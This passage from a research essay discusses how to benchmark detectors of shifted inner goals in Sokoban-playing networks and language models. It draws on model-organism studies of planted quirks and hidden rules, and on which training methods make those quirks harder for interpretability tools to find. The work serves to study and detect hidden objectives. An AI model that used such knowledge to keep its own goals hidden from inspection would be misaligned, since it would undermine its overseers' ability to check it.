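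A study of language models supports that advice. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to have harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, and measured how easily interpretability methods could find them. Retraining with the data in a different order usually changed the results very little, but changing the training method often changed them a lot. They tried different data orders for only one quirk, though, and the colour experiment shows that a new seed can change the target itself.

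The benchmark also needs to measure false positives. The researchers would run the detector on 20 unshifted siblings and count how often it reported anything other than the ordinary targets. Even if it made no such errors, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 14%, the 95% upper confidence limit. False positives matter more if shifted targets are rare. If 5 of 100 networks were shifted, and the detector caught 4 of them but also flagged 10% of the other 95, it would raise about 13 or 14 alarms, and only 4 would be correct.

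The siblings may be too easy to recognize as unshifted, so the benchmark should also include unshifted networks with strong habits that look like goals, such as Leela's safe play, and some networks that don't plan. The detector should be able to report that it found no inner objective.

### Goals and perception

A critic could say that a network that pushes boxes against bare walls still has its original goal of getting boxes onto targets, but has learned to recognise targets by the wall beside them. The colour experiment partly supports this view. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that their agents' apparent preference for colour over shape comes from the colour channel the agents learned to use to detect the goal. An agent's choice between a green and a red line, which indicates the channel it relies on, accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

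Extra thinking time can rule out some kinds of mistake. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better predictions should make a planner more competent, but could make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively if it evaluates outcomes in a biased way. Similarly, a Sokoban network that pushes boxes to bare wall because it hasn't found a route to the target should do so less often with more thinking steps, while one with a shifted target should do so just as often, or more. But a network that mistakes walls for targets would also keep doing so, because thinking longer about the route wouldn't change what it counts as a target.

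Researchers could test for misperception by probing the network on the distinguishing levels to see whether its activations still separate target tiles from bare wall. If they don't, the network may be unable to tell the two apart. If they do, the network has the information but sends boxes to the bare wall anyway, which makes a simple misperception less likely. Arghal and colleagues similarly compared actions with a decoded map. The test isn't conclusive, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

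The distinction may matter little in the Sokoban network. Its target detectors are among the closest things it has to a represented goal, so changing what they respond to may be the only way its goal can shift. A case like this is still a fair test of a method meant to predict where boxes will go on new levels. It is a fair test of a method meant to read the criterion used to compare plans only if researchers have shown that the network has such a criterion and that this is what shifted.

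### Planted and natural cases

A planted target may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Garriga-Alonso's first toy models are an early example, and Szablewski and colleagues measured the effect. They made sure that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tested them with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models they had trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in fresh models trained on the outputs of those models. The rate was 10.8% when they built the quirk into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding it afterwards.

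Training a Sokoban network from scratch on levels where a proxy coincides with the intended goal is more like the integrated method, because the network learns to plan and acquires its target at the same time. That is some reason to expect a more realistic test than fine-tuning. But the researchers would still have filtered the levels to make one particular shift possible, while natural levels would contain many weaker coincidences at once.

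Szablewski and colleagues also tried to make quirks harder to find by mixing in unrelated training data. Across eight comparisons using the activation oracle, this substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made no real difference in four. Adding ordinary levels to a Sokoban benchmark's training set therefore wouldn't necessarily make the benchmark harder. It might also remove the shift if those levels separated the wall from the targets.

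Clumsy planting can also make a behaviour harder to detect, because the training can damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that researchers should check that a planted behaviour is present, that the model has kept its general abilities, and that its outputs and activations still look natural. They re-examined 80 language models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, for instance about whether to buy a car. On average, these models had 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% of its score for how natural their reasoning looked. In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens tended to reveal the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

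For Sokoban, the equivalent checks would compare each shifted network with its sibling. The two should be about equal in how often they solve the control levels, how much they gain from thinking steps and how well probes can decode their plans. Researchers would then have to withhold the siblings from the detector, or score it with and without them, because a real system may have no such counterpart. Szablewski and colleagues found that methods generally worked better when they could compare a model with the one it was trained from.

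### From small games to larger models

A detector that works on Sokoban networks may not work on larger systems. In the Sokoban network, single channels represent directions of movement, and a linear probe can read the plan. In GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes recovered much less of the map than nonlinear ones did, and editing one layer at the probed positions had no effect. A detector that relied on finding one channel per direction might classify every Sokoban network correctly but find no such channels in a language model. Szablewski and colleagues found that even among language models with about a billion parameters, the training methods that made quirks easiest to find sometimes differed between base models.

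Failure in Sokoban would be more informative, because researchers know so much about how the network plans. If a detector can't distinguish between two small networks with readable plans, one that aims for targets and one that aims for walls, there is little reason to trust its results on a model whose plans nobody can yet edit reliably. The exception would be a method that depends on something small networks lack, such as the ability to answer questions in words.
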